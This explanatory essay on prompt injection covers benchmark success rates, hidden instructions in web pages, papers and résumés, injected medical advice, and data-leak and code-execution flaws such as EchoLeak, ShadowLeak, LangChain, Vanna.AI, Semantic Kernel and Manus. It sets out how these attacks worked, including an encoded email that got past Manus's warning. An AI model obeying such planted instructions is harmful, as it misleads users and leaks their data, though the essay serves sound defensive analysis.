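System cards, in which developers report the tests they ran on a new model, differ widely in what they disclose about prompt injection. In VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison, Anthropic gave rates for four settings, several of them with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test with known attacks on connectors, and Google gave none for its Gemini 3 models.

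Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models, in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards. The table also includes two of Anthropic's own tests and a figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

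| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success per attempt | Success at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | – | 2.3% |

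The benchmark uses a good but fixed list of attacks. The computer test used an adaptive attacker trained directly on the scenarios, which Anthropic calls a deliberately permissive assumption.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own October figures, the newer GPT-6 Sol is 99.99 percent robust to direct injection and 97.13 percent robust to indirect injection, so 2.87 percent of indirect injections succeed. Such a score can make a model seem safer than it is. Help Net Security's article on GPT-Red reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 97 percent on several indirect injection benchmarks, which fits the 3.1 percent in the table, but the table also shows that an attacker with fifteen tries succeeds against that model one time in five.

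Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small, cheap model, Haiku 5.5, roughly matches the large ones against adaptive attackers but does worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

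Such resistance is far from universal. On Gray Swan's tracker, the openly available Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3 percent chance of falling to at least one of fifteen attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a figure of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### A small chance, many times over

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

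$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. The chance passes one half at the 69th attempt. So if the attempts are independent, a defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 won't stop a patient attacker for long.

Measured attempts are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that older model's failure rates on a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. The formula would turn 4.7 percent into 38 percent after ten attempts and more than 99 percent after a hundred. (That the last measured figure is also 63 percent is a coincidence.)

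In the computer test in the table, the formula predicts that 200 attempts per scenario, each with a 0.54 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once in about two thirds of the scenarios, or nine of the fourteen. The attacker succeeded in only one. Since 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts is about 15, all 15 or so successes came from that scenario, where roughly one attempt in thirteen worked. An average over easy and hard scenarios overstates how quickly repeated attempts succeed in more scenarios, because the extra attempts go to scenarios where the attack has already worked or hardly ever will.

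Attempts can also fail together because they are much the same attack. If a model has learned to ignore an idea, a thousand variants of it may be little more likely to succeed than a single attempt. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many successful attacks may be variants of one attack, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

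The formula is wrong in the other direction when an attacker learns between attempts. In the experiments by Deep and colleagues, long stretches of near-zero scores ended in a sudden, almost complete leak, so the early rounds did not predict the later success rate. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a similar effect for attacks closer to jailbreaks. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits with one message to nearly 25 percent over a whole conversation. However, someone who plants text on a web page usually gets no reply to learn from, and repeated attempts on one target give its owner more chances to notice.

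But many agents may read the same planted page. If 10,000 do and the attack works 1 percent of the time, it hijacks 100 agents on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence only affects how much the number varies from page to page. If the agents all run the same model on similar tasks, one page might hijack thousands of them and the next page none.

### Whether the flaw is inherent

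Many researchers and companies now doubt that prompt injection has a complete solution. Damianakis and Psounis describe a broad consensus that it is "not solvable, only containable", and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. Yet measured attack success rates have dropped quickly. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, both from 2026, the success rate per attempt fell from 31.5 to 3.70 percent in web browsing and from 7.14 to 0.54 percent in the computer test. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also block dangerous tool calls, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

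David C's argument does not rule out such progress. The model only predicts the next token, but training can make that prediction depend heavily on the role markers. The gains don't come automatically with more capable models. Without added safeguards, the attacks in the browsing test succeeded 29.7 percent of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, the less powerful model.

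His argument does establish that training provides no guarantee. A system card covers only the attacks that somebody tried, so its evidence is only as good as the attackers were. A parameterised query, by contrast, prevents the database from running any supplied value as SQL, including values that nobody has thought of.

This also applies to a score of zero. If no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The result doesn't support any conclusion about new kinds of attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts how a commissioned test of one Anthropic product found a success rate of 0.00 percent, and a researcher using a purpose-built attack later reported 60 to 80 percent on a small sample.

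So it is fair to call the vulnerability "inherent" in the sense that nobody can certify a model as immune, but the word is misleading if it implies that models can't get better at resisting injection. A low and falling rate of successful injections may be good enough for a shop that sorts complaints, since a failure puts a ticket in the wrong place in the queue. David C suggests that an LLM may not be suitable for a task where a single successful injection would be intolerable.

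## Harm without code execution: skewed answers, leaked data and unwanted actions

A complaint that jumps the queue does the furniture shop very little harm, but prompt injection can do much more without running any of the attacker's code. The harm depends on who reads the model's answer, where the application can send text, and what its tools can do.

### Web pages that flatter a product

In December 2024, shortly after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a search tool, the Guardian tested it on web pages containing hidden text and reported that this text could change the tool's answers (Evershed, 2024, *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*). The newspaper built a fake product page for a camera and asked ChatGPT about it, according to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. When hidden text instructed the model to rate the camera only positively,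 it did so even though the reviews on the page were negative. The Star (2025) cites the Guardian's warning that a long hidden passage praising a product could have the same effect without giving an instruction.

This was a demonstration on a 2024 product, and we can't tell from it how often the trick would have worked. The harm is also limited, because a shopper has to believe the summary and act on it. Anyone who opens the page can see the bad reviews, though people use summaries largely to avoid doing that.

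### Papers that ask for a good review

Some volunteer reviewers for scientific conferences now leave the work to a chatbot, and some authors try to exploit this by hiding instructions to language models in their papers. The newspaper Nikkei found such instructions in 17 papers, with lead authors from 14 institutions, as quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Ten days after Nikkei's report, the journal Nature published its own count of 18 preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such prompts by type. Ten ask for a positive review, three ask the model to recommend acceptance, two ask for both, and three outline the review, including the strengths it should praise.

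It is less clear whether these prompts worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test on two papers, which the model had already scored 8.3 and 8 on average without any hidden prompt. The model also kept listing weaknesses after a prompt told it not to. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, got acceptance rates of up to 100 percent with very simple injections, but many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95 percent of the time without them, so the injections could not raise those rates much.

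Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, avoided this problem by measuring the effect only on papers to which a model had given less than 8 out of 10. They had twelve models review 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once in its original form and once with an added instruction to write only a positive review. A doctored font made the instruction look like a copyright notice to human readers, while software that extracted the text got the instruction. These are the results for four of the models at two of the three conferences:

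| Model | NeurIPS 2022: below 8 without injection | Of those, raised to 8 or more | ICLR 2025: below 8 without injection | Of those, raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 94.1% | 59.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3% | 65.4% | 13.3% | 62.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 0.3% | 96.0% | 0.4% |

The differences between models are enormous, and newer models do not always resist better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, gave way about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was almost a year older. The percentages also need some care. At ICLR 2025, the injection raised 62.6 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's low-scoring papers to 8 or more, but these were only about 25 of some 300 papers, because the model had already given the great majority at least an 8. (About three quarters of that sample were papers the conference had accepted,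 which partly excuses the generosity.)

Li and colleagues also report that the injection reduced the number of criticisms in roughly a third of the reviews of low-scoring papers, even for models whose scores hardly changed. This result is harder to interpret, since many reviews might contain fewer criticisms the second time a model writes them, even without an injection.

### What happened in real reviews

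Experiments like these leave out the human reviewer, who might notice that a review is too kind. The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, ended up testing this when they used prompt injection on their own reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for each submitted paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both phrases by coincidence.

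The organisers acted only on reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models. They found that 506 of these reviewers had written 795 reviews that broke the rule, about 1 percent of all reviews. A person checked each violation. The conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. In tests before the submission deadline, most of the leading models had followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

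That rate is for a harmless request, and a model might be more reluctant to praise a bad paper. But the 795 reviews show that text planted by a third party can pass through a chatbot into a real decision process without the responsible person removing it. The true number was probably higher, because the method catches only careless users. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the method was easy to get around and that the trick was public for almost the whole review period.

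Hidden instructions can also harm people who didn't write them. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026 hid prompts in papers to catch reviews produced with AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He withdrew the rejection after finding a similar prompt in a second paper.

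### Résumés that rank themselves first

A recruiter with hundreds of applications may read only those software ranks highest. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how far one added sentence can move a candidate up such a ranking. They wrote ten synthetic résumés for a job in IT support and had a model rank them in 100 rounds, presenting them in random order. They then added to one résumé either a sentence of praise with no new facts or a sentence ordering the model to rank that candidate first. The rank gain is the candidate's rank without the sentence minus the rank with it.

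When all ten candidates had five years of experience, each kind of sentence raised a candidate about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2. That is close to the largest possible average gain of 4.5 places, since equally good candidates start at an average rank of 5.5 and can't rise above first. With GPT-4o-mini, praise raised a candidate 0.6 places and the order raised a candidate 2.4.

In another pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had only five. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the injected instruction raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places on average. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems too mild for this result. Even if these candidates had all started in last place, they would have finished at 3.5 on average, ahead of some of the more experienced applicants.

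The advantage shrinks as more candidates cheat, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it is close to zero once about 80 percent do. Part of this is simple arithmetic. If $m$ of $N$ equally good candidates add the sentence, the best they can do is to fill the top $m$ places, so their average gain is at most

$$\frac{N+1}{2} - \frac{m+1}{2} = \frac{N-m}{2}.$$

With ten candidates, that is one place when eight cheat and zero when all ten do. A model that obeyed every injected instruction as far as possible would show the same decline, so the decline isn't evidence that the model has become harder to fool.

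Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector on 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. The detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1 percent, for hidden text. They estimate that it was right about 86 percent of the time. In more than 90 percent of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was only keywords, such as lists of skills, with no instruction to a model. That leaves roughly 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or one in 1,400.

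Zhang and colleagues count hidden keywords as prompt injection, but applicants were already hiding them in résumés in 2019, when the target was ordinary keyword search. If the definition required the model to follow an instruction, most of these résumés would not count. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. The study measures attempts, so it can't show whether any of these applicants got an interview.

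### Dangerous medical advice

Injected text can also make a model give advice that endangers the person asking. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between a patient and one of three small models. The injected text promoted an unsuitable treatment, in some cases by citing invented studies. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of the 108 without one. When the patient then asked about safety, the models maintained the unsafe recommendation in 75 of the 108 injected conversations, so patients can't rely on asking the same assistant again to check its advice.

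The researchers also tested larger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on the case of a pregnant patient with nausea. In 14 of 15 attempts, the model recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects.

Fifteen attempts at one scenario is a small sample, and the set-up favoured the attacker. The injected text arrived inside the patient's own message, as if malicious code in the browser had altered it on the way. An attacker with that much control could presumably change the answer on the patient's screen instead. The experiment shows how easily text in a user's message can override medical caution, but it is weaker evidence about instructions on a web page, which newer models give lower priority.

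### How a picture can carry out private text

A false answer does harm only if somebody relies on it, but a leak can happen even if the user ignores the answer, because displaying the answer may be enough to send the data out.

Chat models usually write Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the application turns into formatted text. To include an image, the model writes only its web address, and the user's browser fetches the picture from that server. An address can contain extra text, as in `https://example.com/table.png?size=small`, and the server receives all of it. If an attacker gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with a sentence from a private document, the browser sends that sentence to the attacker when it tries to load the picture. The server doesn't need to return a picture, so the user may see only a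 broken image.

A link can carry text in the same way, but only if the user clicks on it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker's email could make Copilot search the victim's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

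EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security discovered in the same product in January 2025, removed the need for a click. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot but reads like an ordinary business request.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's emails and files for relevant material, and adds the attacker's email to the context window along with internal documents.
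3. The model follows the email's instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's address contains sensitive details from the context window.
4. The application tries to load the image, and the request carries those details to the attacker.

Microsoft had three defences against this, and each had a gap. A classifier was supposed to detect injections, but the email was worded as if for a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved servers, but these included a Microsoft service that could fetch other addresses on request.

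Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot something that causes it to retrieve the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. "Weaponized" is a strong word here, since Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

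The flaw still received a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both describe it as a flaw that lets an attacker without an account disclose information over the network.

Such a leak is limited by what the assistant can read for that user and by whether there is a way to send the data out. Blocking the way out is comparatively easy, because ordinary code decides what the application displays. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer rendering links. The model may be just as vulnerable to prompt injection after such a fix, but the text it writes stays on the user's screen.

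### Tools that do what they were built for

Controlling the display doesn't help if the agent can contact the outside world by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail account. OpenAI had given the agent both abilities on purpose. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that data. Visiting a page sends its address to the server that hosts it, so the visit would deliver the data to the attacker.

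In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it. Neither ShadowLeak nor EchoLeak has any known victims.

An agent's email permissions limit the harm that prompt injection can do. If the agent can send messages to any address, an injected instruction can make it forward a confidential message to the attacker. If it can permanently delete messages, an injected instruction can make it do that too. An agent with read-only access to the mailbox can do neither, even if the injection successfully manipulates the model.

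A tool can help leak data even when the agent can't choose the recipient. Suppose the furniture shop gives its ticket agent a tool that replies to customers and accepts only a ticket number and some text. In an attack through a complaint, the attacker is the customer who filed the ticket, so the reply goes to the attacker. If the agent can also open other customers' tickets, the reply might include their names and addresses. The shop could prevent this by letting the agent open only the ticket it is working on.

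Even a narrow tool allows some misuse. If an injection makes the ticket agent set a wrong priority, the database will record it as a normal change by an authorised program, so the shop may struggle to find out which changes came from an attack.

### Why a wrong answer can matter as much as a wrong action

Bad output is often the minor case, since text on a screen does nothing until somebody acts on it. A shopper who buys a poor camera can return it, and a conference paper normally gets several reviews, so a single flattering one may not determine whether it is accepted.

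But a person who sees only what the model has selected is a weak check. If a recruiter interviews the top three of ten applicants, a gain of four places can easily decide who gets an interview. The applicant who drops to fourth place loses that interview through no fault of their own, and the recruiter has no particular reason to look at the fourth résumé. The interviews may not reveal the mistake either, since all three candidates may be qualified.

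In other applications, no person reads the output. Suppose the shop has a model classify each damage claim as "confirmed" or "doubtful", and a separate program refunds the confirmed ones. The model has no payment tool and makes no tool calls, so someone reviewing its permissions would find nothing dangerous. But a customer can get money from the shop by writing a complaint that makes the model answer "confirmed".

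The possible damage depends on what the next program accepts. If the refund program accepts only those two words and refuses large claims, the attacker can get at most a limited refund per complaint. But an attacker may be able to choose what the next program does if it runs whatever text the model writes as a database query or source code.

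## Programs that run what the model writes

The simplest such program is a calculator. Suppose the furniture shop wants an assistant on its website that answers questions about prices. Language models make mistakes in long sums, so the developer has the model write each sum as a Python expression and lets Python work it out. The core of the program is two lines, in which `ask_model` sends the customer's question to the model along with a system prompt:

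```
expression = ask_model(question)
answer = eval(expression)
```

`eval` is a Python function that evaluates text as a Python expression and returns the result. The system prompt tells the model to reply with one arithmetic expression and nothing else.

### A calculator that trusts the model

A customer asks for the total price of four 89-euro chairs with 15 percent off. The model writes `4 * 89 * 0.85`, Python calculates 302.6, and the website shows the price.

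Another customer asks the assistant to reply with exactly `print("hello")`. If the model complies, `eval` receives an expression as valid as the sum, and Python calls the `print` function. "hello" appears in the output of the shop's server, and the customer sees "None", the value that `print` returns.

That is harmless, but the customer has chosen which function the server calls. Python also has functions that open files and load further code, and some of these functions can start shell commands. If the customer had chosen one of those instead of `print`, this would be RCE with the permissions of the shop's web application.

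The developer's error is to trust the output. The system prompt asks for arithmetic, so the developer assumed that arithmetic would come back, but a system prompt only makes that likely. `eval` also accepts far more than a calculator needs. A small parser that accepts only numbers, brackets and the four basic operators would reject `print("hello")` no matter what the customer typed or how the model responded. (If the developer also allows powers, the parser needs a size limit, because a very short expression can produce a number with hundreds of millions of digits.)

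The risk depends on where the program runs. If the calculator ran on the customer's own laptop, the customer could attack only their own machine. An outsider could still attack that machine if the program added text from elsewhere, such as a supplier's product description, to the question.

*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, describes the risk of nearly the same design, a web application that has a model write code for maths problems and then runs it. An attacker might get the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

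### Where text becomes code

A sink is a point in a program where text is interpreted as code, a query or a command. In the calculator, the sink is the call to `eval`. Improper output handling is OWASP's term for passing model output to other software without checking it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives examples for most of the sinks below.

| Sink | What happens to the text | What an attacker may gain |
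|---|---|---|
| Python's `eval` and `exec` | Python runs it as code | Control of the application's process |
| A shell | The operating system carries it out as commands | The same |
| A database | The database runs it as a query | Other people's data, or changed records |
| A web page | The reader's browser interprets it as HTML or JavaScript | Actions under the reader's login |
| An email template | The application inserts it into a message | A phishing email that comes from the company |
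| A file path | The program reads or writes the file it names | Access to files outside the intended folder |

Attackers used the web page sink long before language models existed, in an attack called cross-site scripting. The code runs in the reader's browser, which keeps it away from most of the computer, so people don't normally call the attack RCE. EchoLeak used the same sink to make the browser fetch a picture, without running any of the attacker's code.

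Some template languages can also evaluate expressions, so model output that becomes part of the template itself can run on the server. A terminal treats certain character sequences as instructions, for example to change colours or move the cursor, so printing model output there can do more than display text.

OWASP's database example is an application that runs a model's SQL without proper parameterisation. A parameterised query works well if the model only supplies a value, such as a ticket number. But many applications have the model translate a whole question into SQL, so the model also writes the query template and the developer can't set it in advance. The developer can still limit the damage by connecting to the database through an account that can only read certain tables.

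### LangChain's calculator

LangChain is an open-source library of ready-made parts for building LLM applications. One part, LLMMathChain, answered maths questions much as the shop's calculator does. It evaluated mathematical expressions with `exec`, which is like `eval` but runs whole programs, according to *CVE-2023-29374* in the security company Wiz's database. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), dates from April 2023 and describes "prompt injection attacks that can execute arbitrary code" in every LangChain version up to 0.0.131.

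INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8. The score is for an attack over the network that requires no account and no action by a user. That fits an application that offers LLMMathChain on a public web page, but not a student's script on a laptop, even though both contain the same library.

Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-29374 langchain* (2023), another database entry, adds a figure from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that somebody will attack a flaw within thirty days. The estimate was about 1.6 percent. That is higher than for roughly four in five catalogued flaws, but it shows that a critical score doesn't mean an attack is likely in any given month.

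### A search through eleven frameworks

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) investigated how common such flaws were. They wrote a tool called LLMSmith and ran it on eleven Python frameworks, including LangChain.

LLMSmith searches the framework's files for sinks, which are calls to functions such as `exec` and `eval`, and works backwards from them. It finds the function that contains each call, then whatever calls that function, and so on until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. The path from that function to the sink is a call chain.

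LLMSmith is fast because it maps only the files it needs. It took about six seconds for LangChain and another framework, LlamaIndex, together, while a general-purpose tool that maps whole projects ran on them for more than a day and produced nothing. The tradeoff is that LLMSmith doesn't track data, so Liu and colleagues had to check by hand whether an attacker's text could reach the sink at the end of each chain.

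They found 51 call chains, 44 of which could run arbitrary code. In some of the others, an attacker had no control over what the sink received. Auto-GPT, an early agent, had two chains but no flaw by their count, because it ran Python code in a separate container. (Even this was not foolproof. Other researchers had already found a way out of Auto-GPT's container by overwriting one of its configuration files.)

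The 44 chains led to 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of them RCE and one that let an attacker read and write files. Liu and colleagues received 13 CVE numbers, six of them with a score of 9.8. A prompt triggers 17 of the 20. For the other three, the attacker gets the application to load a prepared file or sends a request directly to its programming interface, so not all 20 count as prompt injection. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a later dataset of 116 flaws and also uses two classes, "LLM-in-the-loop" and "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities, apparently to make a similar distinction.

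The frameworks varied widely in how hard they were to exploit. With LangChain, an attacker could simply ask for code to be run. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables of data, places the user's question in a long, detailed prompt, and the model often ignored a short malicious request inside it. PandasAI's developers had also restricted which keywords and functions the generated code could use, so the researchers needed one trick to influence the model and another to get around the restrictions. LlamaIndex's developers fixed the flaw the researchers reported, but the researchers then got around the fix through a third-party library.

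### Attacks on live applications

A flaw in a framework can harm people only once someone builds an application on the flawed part. Liu and colleagues therefore searched GitHub for projects that used any of six vulnerable functions and checked the project descriptions for the address of a running website. They found 24 applications with public source code this way. They found 27 more by searching app directories and social networks for keywords typical of the first group, such as "data analysis".

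LLMSmith then tested each application through its web page. It first submitted a simple sum to check that the application worked. Next, it submitted questions that a model can hardly answer by guessing, such as the hash (a kind of fingerprint) of a random string, because some applications returned plausible but made-up output for code they had never run. If the application passed, LLMSmith prompted it to run a harmless system command, such as listing a folder. The last steps tested whether the server could contact an outside machine, and whether it would download and run a script that opened a reverse shell.

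| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 16 |
| SQL injection | 1 |
| Application broken or crashing | 13 |
| No ability to run code | 10 |
| Restrictions on what users could ask | 3 |
| Code ran in the user's own browser | 2 |
| Other or unknown reasons for failure | 6 |

The researchers got a reverse shell on the servers of 14 of the 16 applications with RCE, and on four of those servers they could also become root, the administrator account with unlimited permissions.

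The success rate is one in three, but this isn't an estimate for LLM applications in general, because Liu and colleagues looked for applications likely to be vulnerable. But the 51 also include 13 that didn't work properly and ten that couldn't run code. The researchers broke into 17 of the remaining 28, or about 61 percent. They succeeded much more often when they could read the source code, breaking into 14 of those 24 applications and only three of the other 27, though nine of the 27 didn't run code.

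For seven of the 16 applications, the researchers only had to ask for the command. For another seven they had to manipulate the model, and for the remaining two they had to get around restrictions on the code.

The two applications that ran code in the user's browser used Pyodide, a version of Python for browsers, so an attacker who gets one to run harmful code runs it on their own computer. Liu and colleagues note that few developers choose this approach, because the first visit can be very slow and Pyodide supports only some of the libraries that generated code might need.

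### Vanna.AI's charts

Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people question a database in ordinary language. Researchers at the software company JFrog expected to find a dangerous SQL injection in it. What they found, as JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes, was a flaw in the part that draws charts. By default, Vanna handled a question in four steps:

1. The model writes an SQL query that should answer the question.
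2. Vanna runs the query on the database.
3. Vanna sends the question, the query and a description of the result's columns to the model, and asks for Python code that draws a chart.
4. Vanna passes this code to `exec`.

The user's words reach the third step in both the question and the query. The database rejects a query that isn't valid SQL, and no chart follows, but a valid query can contain any text between quotation marks. The researchers used such text to pass an instruction from the first model call to the second, where the model added their code to the chart program. Checking that the SQL was valid would not have caught this. The database, the first sink, worked correctly, but the query it received was also part of a prompt that led to another sink.

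The maintainer responded with a guide to hardening the library, which protects only applications whose developers follow it. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw's technical impact as total and lists a proof of concept.

Tong Liu, first author of the LLMSmith study, independently found the same flaw, which received a second CVE number. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) gives JFrog's entry a score of 8.1, while Liu and colleagues list 9.8 for theirs. Anyone who counts critical prompt injection CVEs could therefore count this flaw once, twice or not at all.

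### A hotel search in Semantic Kernel

The developers of LangChain and Vanna knew they were running code from a model, but Microsoft (2026) describes a case in which the model supplied only a city name. Microsoft's security researchers built a demonstration agent that finds hotels, using Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework for building agents. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model makes a tool call with "Paris" as the city.

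The city is less safe than the ticket number in `get_ticket`, though it looks just as harmless, because the framework pasted it into a line of Python that compared it with each hotel's record, and ran the line with `eval`. A "city" with the right punctuation could end the comparison early and add the attacker's own code, as in SQL injection. In the demonstration, a single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the machine that hosted the agent.

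Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger. Before running the line, the framework checked its overall form, searched it for a list of forbidden names and took away Python's built-in functions. The researchers still got through, because Python offers many routes to the same function and the list had gaps. The repaired version mainly specifies what the line may contain: comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic, fixed values and a few safe functions. This is the calculator's parser again, in a larger form. (A search that compared the city with the stored records as plain text wouldn't need to generate code in the first place.)

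Microsoft found another flaw in the .NET version of the framework, where the agent could run Python in a sandbox on Microsoft's cloud. A helper function copied files from the sandbox to the host, the machine running the agent. Somebody had mistakenly marked this function as a tool for the model, so the model could choose where to save files on the host. An injected prompt could make the agent write a script in the sandbox and copy it to the host's Windows Startup folder. The script would then run outside the sandbox the next time the user logged in.

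In that attack, the model supplies a dangerous file path, and Windows runs the file saved there. The application itself never evaluates the model's output as code. Microsoft's main fix was to remove the marking that let the model call the function. It also added a check on where developers' own code can save files.

Microsoft, which makes the framework, demonstrated both attacks itself and reports no victims. The hotel flaw affected only agents with a particular kind of data store and default settings. Users can't tell from an upgrade whether anyone attacked an agent earlier, so Microsoft advises them to check the host for suspicious programs that the agent started before the upgrade.

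### An email that Manus decoded

Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* covers an attack on it by the security firm Salt Labs. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus recognised it as malicious and told the owner. Salt Labs concluded that the agent had begun to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism interrupted it.

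The researchers then tried various encodings, and the one that worked was an obscure way of writing JavaScript that looks like gibberish. Manus ran the text, apparently to decode it and show the email's contents, and this executed the researchers' program on the agent's server. Manus warned the owner afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

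The program was a basic JavaScript statement, so the test shows that a stranger's email could become running code, but not how much an attacker could then have reached. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* gives some idea. It describes an earlier attack in which injected instructions made Manus reveal the address and password of a code editor on its own machine. The researcher, who reported this in June 2025, logged in and had full control of the machine, including any documents and secrets on it. The attack needed no disguised code because Manus already had a powerful enough tool.

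Unlike the shop's calculator, Manus is meant to run code, as are coding agents, which are given a shell on purpose. Its developers therefore can't replace its interpreter with a parser for arithmetic.

### An old flaw with a new input

Most of these flaws had names before anyone built applications on language models. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw, whereas CVE lists individual flaws. CWE-94, code injection, covers programs that build code from outside text without controlling what that code can do. CWE-77, command injection, covers the same mistake with commands. The shop's calculator is an example of CWE-94, and would be an example of CWE-77 if it passed the model's output to a shell.

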